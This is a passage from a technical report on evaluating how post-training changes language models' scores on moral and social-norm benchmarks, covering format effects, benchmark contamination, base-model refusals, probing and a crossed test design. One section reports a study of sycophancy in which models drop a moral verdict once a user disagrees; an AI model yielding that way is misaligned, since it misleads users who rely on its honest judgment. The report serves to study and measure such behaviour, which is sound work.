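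However, a correlation does not show that the two kinds of model perform equally well. If instruction tuning added 20 points on every task, the correlation would be perfect and the training effect would still be 20 points. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid comparing scores directly because they consider it unfair when the tuned models have seen far more task data than fits in a prompt. Their result makes it less likely that instruction tuning creates abilities unrelated to those of the base model, but it does not establish the size of any improvement.

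### Learning the format or learning the norms

Fine-tuning a base model on the training questions of a norm benchmark teaches it both the format and the norms. Suppose a base model scores 52% on ETHICS and its chat version 83%, and both score 88% after training on the ETHICS questions. The base model may have already known the norms and learned to report them, or it may have learned from the ETHICS labels what the chat model had already learned in post-training. Either would close the gap, so the result doesn't show which happened.

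This is a serious objection to using a norm benchmark's own training set, but it is weaker against other kinds of practice. The questions that removed the gap on HellaSwag were collected for a different test, and Wang and Heckel describe them as mostly reading comprehension. Wang and Heckel's own method supplies a single answer. If either kind of practice closed a gap on ETHICS, it would be unlikely to have done so by teaching the model ethics.

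Another check is to score whole answers before any fine-tuning. On MMLU, the newer models' lead was already missing under whole-answer scoring, so familiarity with the format is a convincing explanation there. If a chat model led its base model on a norm test under both letter and whole-answer scoring, and kept its lead after practice on unrelated questions, familiarity with the format would no longer be a good explanation.

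Equal practice could also help explain why a score falls, as NORMCRAFT's multiple-choice score did after training on open-ended cultural scenarios. Giving that model practice with multiple-choice questions on neutral subjects would show how much of the drop was due to format.

A chat model may also have been trained on questions from the norm benchmark itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that many influential instruction-tuning collections contain or draw on benchmark training sets. Social IQa and ETHICS include training questions, and Zeng and Mai have turned ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 into instruction data. When developers do not publish their data, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model was trained on such questions.

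If the instruction-tuned model has trained on the benchmark, its lead may combine knowledge of what people consider acceptable with familiarity with three-option questions and with the habits of the benchmark's annotators. Training both models equally on that benchmark would remove all three advantages at once, but a second norm benchmark, with different annotators and no link to the training data, can help separate them. General knowledge of norms should raise scores on both benchmarks, while familiarity with one group of annotators' habits should help mainly on that group's benchmark.

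### How instruction data gets into base models

Developers often train base models on instruction data or choose the training data partly by benchmark results, so these models are not the untreated side of the comparison that this report has so far taken them to be. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining, and that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to resemble tasks such as question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixture partly by its benchmark results. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the practice has continued. Olmo 3, from 2025, had instruction data in its midtraining.

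Developers can also fit pretraining to a test without adding instructions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to individual benchmark questions. A classifier learns to predict these rankings, then scores the rest of the collection and selects the documents to keep. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so this differs from copying the test. A base model trained on the selected documents would still have more relevant preparation than one trained on ordinary web text.

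### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests, which people usually associate with post-training. In one set of 100 such requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. These figures are approximate because they come from matching common opening phrases of refusals. They also concern requests for help, not questions about norms.

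Researchers disagree about why this happens. Web text collected since late 2022 contains replies written by ChatGPT, and a base model can learn to imitate them. Qwen 2's developers also added instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models to the pretraining data. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe material out of the pretraining text. Removing harmful replies could make a refusal relatively more likely, though nobody has isolated that effect in Gemma 2.

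These cannot be the only causes, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, even though its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. A refusal can also be a reasonable prediction of how the text continues. If the prompt presents a conversation in which a user asks an assistant for something harmful, many writers would have the assistant decline.

Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a documented public collection, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. A tester who adds such a description to make a base model usable may therefore be adding part of the behaviour that they attribute to post-training.

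### What an already prepared base model does to the comparison

Write *P* for a base model that has seen only ordinary text, *B* for the released base model and *C* for the chat model. The total effect of instruction-like data and post-training on a score is then

S(*C*) − S(*P*) = [S(*B*) − S(*P*)] + [S(*C*) − S(*B*)]

Comparing released models measures only the second bracket. If instruction data in pretraining has raised the base model's score, the second bracket shrinks, even if the chat model is as good as before.

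Two versions of OLMo suggest how large this effect can be. On Social IQa, OLMo-7B-0424 scored 41 points higher than OLMo-7B when scored by letter, but no higher when scored by whole answer. OLMo-7B-0424, also known as Olmo 1.7, is the later version, and its pretraining included instruction data. If developers turned each base model into a chat model that scored 80% by letter, the measured effect of that training would be 41 points smaller for the later version. Other changes to the data may also have contributed to the difference between the two base models.

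This may be one reason model families differ in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, where post-training raised most Llama and Mistral scores on Social IQa but lowered Qwen3's. A base model that has had more practice has less to gain from further practice. The evidence is only suggestive, since the families also differ in their pretraining text and post-training methods.

Equal fine-tuning can also correct for such differences between base models. Before fine-tuning, all the Pythia models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 led both Pythia and Llama 2. Afterward, scores in all three families rose with computation along nearly the same line. But if a developer added moral judgments or filtered out offensive text during pretraining, fine-tuning cannot restore a base model unaffected by those choices. Comparing the released base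 model with its chat version can measure only the effects of later training.

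## Comparisons that hold the measurement fixed

Some researchers have given base and post-trained models the same items, prompts and scoring rule and still found large differences between them. These experiments measure how well models predict people's choices, which values they favour and how easily they abandon a moral verdict, so they are only indirect evidence about norm scores. But they show that post-training can change more than a model's ability to handle a test.

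### Predicting what people do in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of base and chat models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions. The decisions come from four kinds of multi-round game: dividing a sum of money, buying from a seller who may be lying, negotiating a price, and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

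Each prompt contained the rules and the play so far, and ended with an unfinished line that a decision word would complete. Shapira and colleagues divided the model's probability for a decision word, such as "accept", by the total probability of the permitted decisions, and correlated the result with what people had done. They counted the comparison as a win for the model with the higher correlation.

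Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons (91%), a ratio of 9.7 to 1. But the base models received plain text and the chat models received their chat templates, so this ratio mixes the effects of training and format. In two controls that gave both models the same format, base models still won by 5.0 to 1 (83%) with plain text and 5.3 to 1 (84%) with the chat template.

The 235 comparisons are fewer than half of the possible 480. Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model assigned, on average, less than 80% of its probability to the permitted decisions, or if both correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 to 100. In the persuasion game, the correlation filter removed 13 of the chat models' 17 wins and 3 of the base models' 35. Base models were ahead whatever the thresholds, but the ratio of nearly ten to one depends on them. The predictions were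 also only modestly accurate, since very few models reached a correlation of 0.5 in any game.

Unreadable answers and sharper probabilities are unlikely explanations for the largest gaps. In the bargaining game, both versions of Llama-3.1-70B put nearly all their probability on the permitted decisions. The base model's correlation with human decisions was 0.39 and the chat model's was −0.27. Sharpening keeps the order of the predictions, so it should not turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The chat models also do not seem to have been answering for themselves instead of predicting other people, because they won only 3 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a participant had decided.

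### A reversal under one scoring rule

Chat models predicted people better when there was no history of play. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on matrix games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The pattern also appeared within the bargaining game, where chat models won 61 to 32 in the first round and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Chat models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though these leads could be chance, and base models were again far ahead in later rounds.

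A format problem alone does not easily produce such a reversal. For items of kind *k*, write

chat score − base score = *T*(*k*) + *F*

where *T*(*k*) is the effect of training on how the model judges that kind of item and *F* is the effect of the format. If *F* is the same for all items, it moves every difference up or down by the same amount. It cannot make the chat model better on one kind and worse on another unless *T* also varies. A general loss of ability after post-training fails as an explanation for the same reason.

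The format could still explain the reversal if its effect depends on the kind of item. Prompts in later rounds are longer and contain more turns, so the chat template might matter more there. The one-shot games also come from a different dataset, in which the models predicted what share of people chose an option rather than what a single person decided. The two format controls cover the multi-round games. Repeating them on the one-shot games, and separately for first and later rounds, would remove much of this doubt.

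The base models' success also depended on the structured ending of the prompt. When Shapira and colleagues replaced it with a plain "Answer:", the probability base models assigned to the permitted decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. A tester who used only the plain ending could have concluded that base models are poor at predicting how people play.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters reward cooperative and fair replies, which moves chat models towards approved behaviour and away from bluffing and retaliation. Their evidence from the one-shot games does not show that post-training improves scores on norm tests, which ask what people approve of instead of what they do. In those games, chat models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual betrayal,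 which few people would call fair. Closeness to the equilibrium is therefore evidence that predictions are "normative" in the sense of rational, but not in the sense of socially approved.

### Training copies of a model in opposite directions

Released chat models have been through many kinds of training. To isolate one kind, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday questions with two reasonable answers each, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including tolerance of uncertainty and individualism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to favour one side and another copy to favour the other. The starting models were Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, which was already a chat model.

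Dierking and colleagues tested every version with the same prompts, scored the option letters and averaged over both orders of the options. After a small part of the supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. Free-form answers also moved towards the trained side, although the models had been trained only on multiple-choice questions.

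Training used the same questions in the same format for both copies and differed only in which answers it favoured. The copies' opposite answers must therefore come from the content of the training, not from familiarity with the test.

The models also became worse at recognising which answer matched a described point of view. A question counted as recognised only if the model was right for both sides, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama-3.1 ended near zero, which suggests that it strongly favoured one side and was not just guessing. A little further training on recognition questions raised its score to over 90% on questions it had not seen. This suggests that the model had retained much of the information, though the extra training may have taught it some.

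Letter scoring probably exaggerated the loss. Some versions that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, the total probability on the two letters also fell from more than 90% before training to below 40%. An unchanged protocol can therefore become a poorer measure of a model as training proceeds.

### Following moral verdicts from pretraining to release

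Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of models from 30 training histories on 240 moral accounts from ETHICS. They measured how easily a model gives up a verdict under pressure, not whether the verdict is right. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict for it, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then added a user's reply. They compared the probabilities of the two words in the model's second verdict:

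yielding = P(verdict changes after disagreement) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

Huang and Cai averaged this over both first verdicts and both orders of the two words. The neutral remark is an important control because Olmo 3 7B, at the end of the first stage of pretraining, changed the verdict 46% of the time without any pressure. Counting every change as yielding would have been badly misleading. All the models received plain text with the speakers labelled as user and assistant, and Huang and Cai marked versions that failed a test with known answers.

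In Olmo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after instruction data was added to midtraining, before any post-training. In Apertus v1 8B, an open Swiss model, yielding rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. Someone comparing only the base and chat models would attribute the rise in Apertus to post-training and miss the earlier rise in Olmo 3. Across 29 histories, the median change between the base and the released model was 0.11, and yielding increased in some and decreased in others.

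Some individual items changed more than these averages. Hermes-3 and Meta's chat model both come from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, Hermes-3's probability of changing its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94, while that of Meta's model rose from 0.49 to 0.60. In most training histories that included supervised fine-tuning, the base model's results did little to predict which items the released model would yield on, beyond what could be predicted from its responses without pressure. Results from the version after preference optimisation usually predicted most of the released model's pattern of yielding.

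Post-training can therefore change a model's answers considerably while leaving its average score almost the same. The size of these changes may still depend on the format. For several released models, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct, results with plain speaker labels agreed less well with results in the chat template.

### Moral information inside base models

Laubrock's probes, described earlier, showed that a base model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, looked for the same pattern in moral judgments. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They described each event in sympathetic, condemning and abstract terms, asked whether the actions were justified, and measured the log-odds of "Yes" over "No".

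In the tuned model, changing the description from condemning to sympathetic raised these log-odds by 12.18 on average, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 200,000 (e^12.18). In the base model, the change was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Yet a linear probe on either model's activations could distinguish the two kinds of description, with 92% accuracy for the base model and 97% for the tuned one.

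Konrad and colleagues then compared two directions in activation space. The framing direction is the average activation for sympathetic descriptions minus the average for condemning ones. The judgment direction makes the output favour "Yes" over "No". The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At layer 25, the cosine was 0.04 in the base model and 0.31 in the tuned one, which is 8.4 times as large when calculated from the unrounded values. The ratio is so high partly because the base model's value is close to zero. Even unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog" gave values of up to 0.05 in the tuned model, but the increase to 0.31 is still clear.

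*Decoded but Unused* also tested whether the tuned model uses this information by copying layer 20 activations from the condemning version of a dilemma into the model's run on the sympathetic version. This recovered 89% of the difference between the two verdicts, and copying in the other direction recovered 52%. For the base model, the paper infers the lack of a causal effect from the unchanged answers, not from such an intervention. The base model's verdicts barely differed, so there was almost nothing to recover.

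The base model may not have been answering the question. If it was unlikely to continue the text with either "Yes" or "No", comparing those two words is weak evidence of its judgment. Adding solved examples to the prompt, or comparing the sentences "the actions were justified" and "the actions were unjustified", would be a fairer test. Without such a test, the experiment shows that tuning connected the description to this particular yes–no answer, but the description may already have influenced judgments that the base model could express in other ways.

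### Controlling for the word "morally"

Base models separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour when they only have to complete a sentence. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions on plain text. They scored each scenario by how strongly the model preferred words such as "right" and "acceptable" to words such as "wrong" as the next word. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a randomly chosen acceptable scenario scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one at least 73% of the time in all 14 models, and about 90% of the time in a typical model.

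Liga and colleagues' main experiment used 227 pairs of short phrases, which five people had checked. In the moral pairs, one phrase described something right and the other something wrong, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs contrasted following and breaking another kind of norm, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. The rest only described something good or bad, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Each phrase ended with either "is morally" or "is", which separates the effect of the content from that of the cue word "morally".

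The researchers had earlier found features, patterns that a separate network picks out of a model's activations, that seemed to respond to moral content. The control showed that these features mostly detected the word "morally" rather than the subject. With the word at the end, they responded nearly as strongly to the harvest as to the moral phrases. Without it, they were almost inactive even for moral phrases.

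A comparison of base and chat models needs the same control. Post-training could change how a model responds to the words "morally" or "acceptable" without changing how it judges the behaviour. If an apparent training effect disappears when the cue word changes, it is weak evidence of a change in moral judgment.

Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They copied each head's output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one and recorded how much the answer changed. For each model, they added up the effects of the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

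The pattern across heads was similar before and after instruction tuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 on the first set of moral phrases. The lowest correlation on the new phrases was 0.78. So on plain text, mostly the same parts of the network produce the verdict in both versions, although the size of their effects can change. This differs from the new connection in Gemma-3-4B, perhaps because completing a sentence suits a base model better than answering yes or no. The tuned models might also work differently inside their chat templates.

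### What a successful probe shows about knowledge

A successful probe shows that someone who already has the right labels can learn to find a distinction in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In Liga and colleagues' experiments, a classifier could tell from the ten heads' output which of five standards a phrase involved, such as morality or etiquette, in 83% of cases. It did equally well with ten heads chosen at random. But removing the direction associated with moral words weakened the moral verdicts by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested. This was true of both base and tuned models, so tuned models can also contain information that is easy to read from their activations but that they hardly use.

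The sympathetic and condemning versions of Konrad and colleagues' dilemmas often have different narrators and vocabulary, so a probe could also separate them by style, without any information about right and wrong. Accuracy on the texts used to train the probe is not useful evidence here, because with 200 texts and 2,560 activation values for each, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling. Konrad and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the probe on dilemmas that had no version in the training texts.

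A probe can also fail when the model has the information, since the information might be at another position in the text or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Probes are most useful for checking whether a model with a low score could know more than its answers show. The evidence that the model knows a norm is stronger if the probe works on new items with closely matched wording, and if changing the activations changes the model's answer.

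### A crossed design

A tester can combine these controls with those from earlier sections to find out whether post-training changed a model's judgment of norms. In a crossed design, the tester runs the test on both models under every version of the protocol.

1. Choose a base model and the chat version made from it, and give both the same items. If possible, use two norm benchmarks with different annotators, and include versions of the items with different cue words.
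2. Score each item by at least two rules, such as the probability of the whole answers and the written reply. Letter scoring can be a third.
3. Present every order of the options and average over the orders within each item.
4. Write several equivalent layouts, for example ten, and run each with and without the chat template for both models. The base model's score with the template shows whether the template's effect arose in post-training. Where a layout contains solved examples, both models should get the same ones.
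5. Add a few questions with obvious answers to each version of the protocol. If a model fails them, its other answers under that version mean little. Decide in advance what to exclude, and report the results with and without the exclusions.
6. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately, and give the smallest and largest differences that they allow.
7. Repeat the test after giving both models the same practice with questions on unrelated subjects.

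Presenting 500 two-option items in two orders and ten layouts takes 10,000 prompts. Running each prompt with and without the template, on two models, before and after practice, takes 80,000 runs for each scoring rule. Huang's study of yes–no bias was far larger.

### Estimates and intervals

Let *y*(*m*, *s*, *i*, *l*) be the score of model *m* under scoring rule *s* on item *i* in layout *l*, averaged over option orders. The paired difference is

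*d*(*s*, *i*, *l*) = *y*(chat, *s*, *i*, *l*) − *y*(base, *s*, *i*, *l*)

The training effect under rule *s*, written *T*(*s*), is the average of *d* over all items and layouts. With *g* for written answers and *p* for probabilities, the interaction is

*I* = *T*(*g*) − *T*(*p*)

This is also the difference between the two models' measurement effects, as in the identity at the start of the report. The tester can calculate the same quantities separately for prompts with and without the chat template.

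Pairing makes the estimate more precise because some items are hard for both models. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 45 points across items, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of about 40 points. If the models were tested on different items, that figure would be 64.

An interval should allow for the choice of layouts as well as items. The tester draws 500 items at random, with replacement, from the original 500, and draws ten layouts from the original ten in the same way. All the scores for an item in a layout stay together. The tester then recalculates *T* and *I*, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results for each as its interval.

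Resampling only the items would treat the layouts as if no others were possible. For *n* items and *L* layouts, and leaving out chance variation within single cells, the standard error of the training effect is roughly

√(σ_items² / *n* + σ_layouts² / *L*)

where the two σ are the standard deviations of the chat–base difference across items and across layouts. Take 40 points for items and 3 points for layouts, about the value estimated earlier for two models whose scores across layouts are only weakly correlated. With 500 items and one layout, the 95% interval is about ±6.8 points. Ten times as many items reduce it only to ±6.0, while ten layouts with the original 500 items reduce it to ±4.0.

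The interaction can be misleading when scores are close to 100%, because they have little room to rise. Huang and Cai compared individual items on the log-odds scale for a similar reason. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as one from 50% to 68%. It is worth checking whether an interaction appears on both the percentage and log-odds scales.

These intervals account for variation across similar items and layouts, but not across model families or repeated runs of the same training. The number of independent families matters more than the number of prompts for a general claim about post-training. Shapira and colleagues' tests treat their comparisons as independent, although 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and some base models share a chat version. Their extremely small p-values are therefore less informative than the fact that base models won most comparisons in each of the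 seven largest families.

### Which patterns support a training effect

The following scores and 95% intervals for three pairs of models are invented. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, with the base model before the arrow and the chat model after it. The intervals are ±4 points for each difference between models and ±5 points for each interaction.

| | Written answers | Probabilities | Interaction | Written answers after equal practice |
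|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 60 → 74 | 68 → 79 | +3 | 71 → 83 |
| Pair B | 52 → 83 | 78 → 76 | +33 | 81 → 83 |
| Pair C | 62 → 73 | 74 → 75 | +10 | 70 → 80 |

Pair A supports the claim that post-training improved the model's judgments on this test. The chat model leads by 14 points on written answers, 11 on probabilities and 12 after practice, and the interaction is compatible with zero. A few missing answers would not change this conclusion. If 3% of the base model's replies and 2% of the chat model's contained no choice, the lead on written answers would be between 11 and 16 points. The chat model might still have learned this benchmark's labels in post-training, so the design includes a second benchmark.

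Pair B is the two invented models from the beginning of the report. Equal practice almost removes the chat model's lead on written answers, which supports the explanation that post-training mainly taught that model to report its answer. If a third of the base model's written replies are unreadable, as assumed at the beginning of the report, and the chat model always gives a choice, the lead could be anywhere between −2 and +31 points.

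Pair C is harder to interpret. The chat model's lead remains after practice, so unfamiliarity with the test is an unlikely cause, but the lead hardly appears in the probabilities. The chat model may reason better before it gives a verdict, or the low ceiling of whole-answer scoring may hide an improvement. The tester could ask both models for a verdict without reasoning and compare their letter scores. If the lead disappears without reasoning, post-training probably improved how the model works out an answer.

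An average difference of zero does not rule out a training effect. Suppose that, under both scoring rules and in most layouts, a chat model gains eight points on questions where nearly everyone agrees and loses eight on contested ones. As with the games, a format problem that affects all questions equally could not produce this result. If instead a gain with the chat template becomes a loss on plain text, the tester should report the two results separately, because their average describes neither way of using the model.
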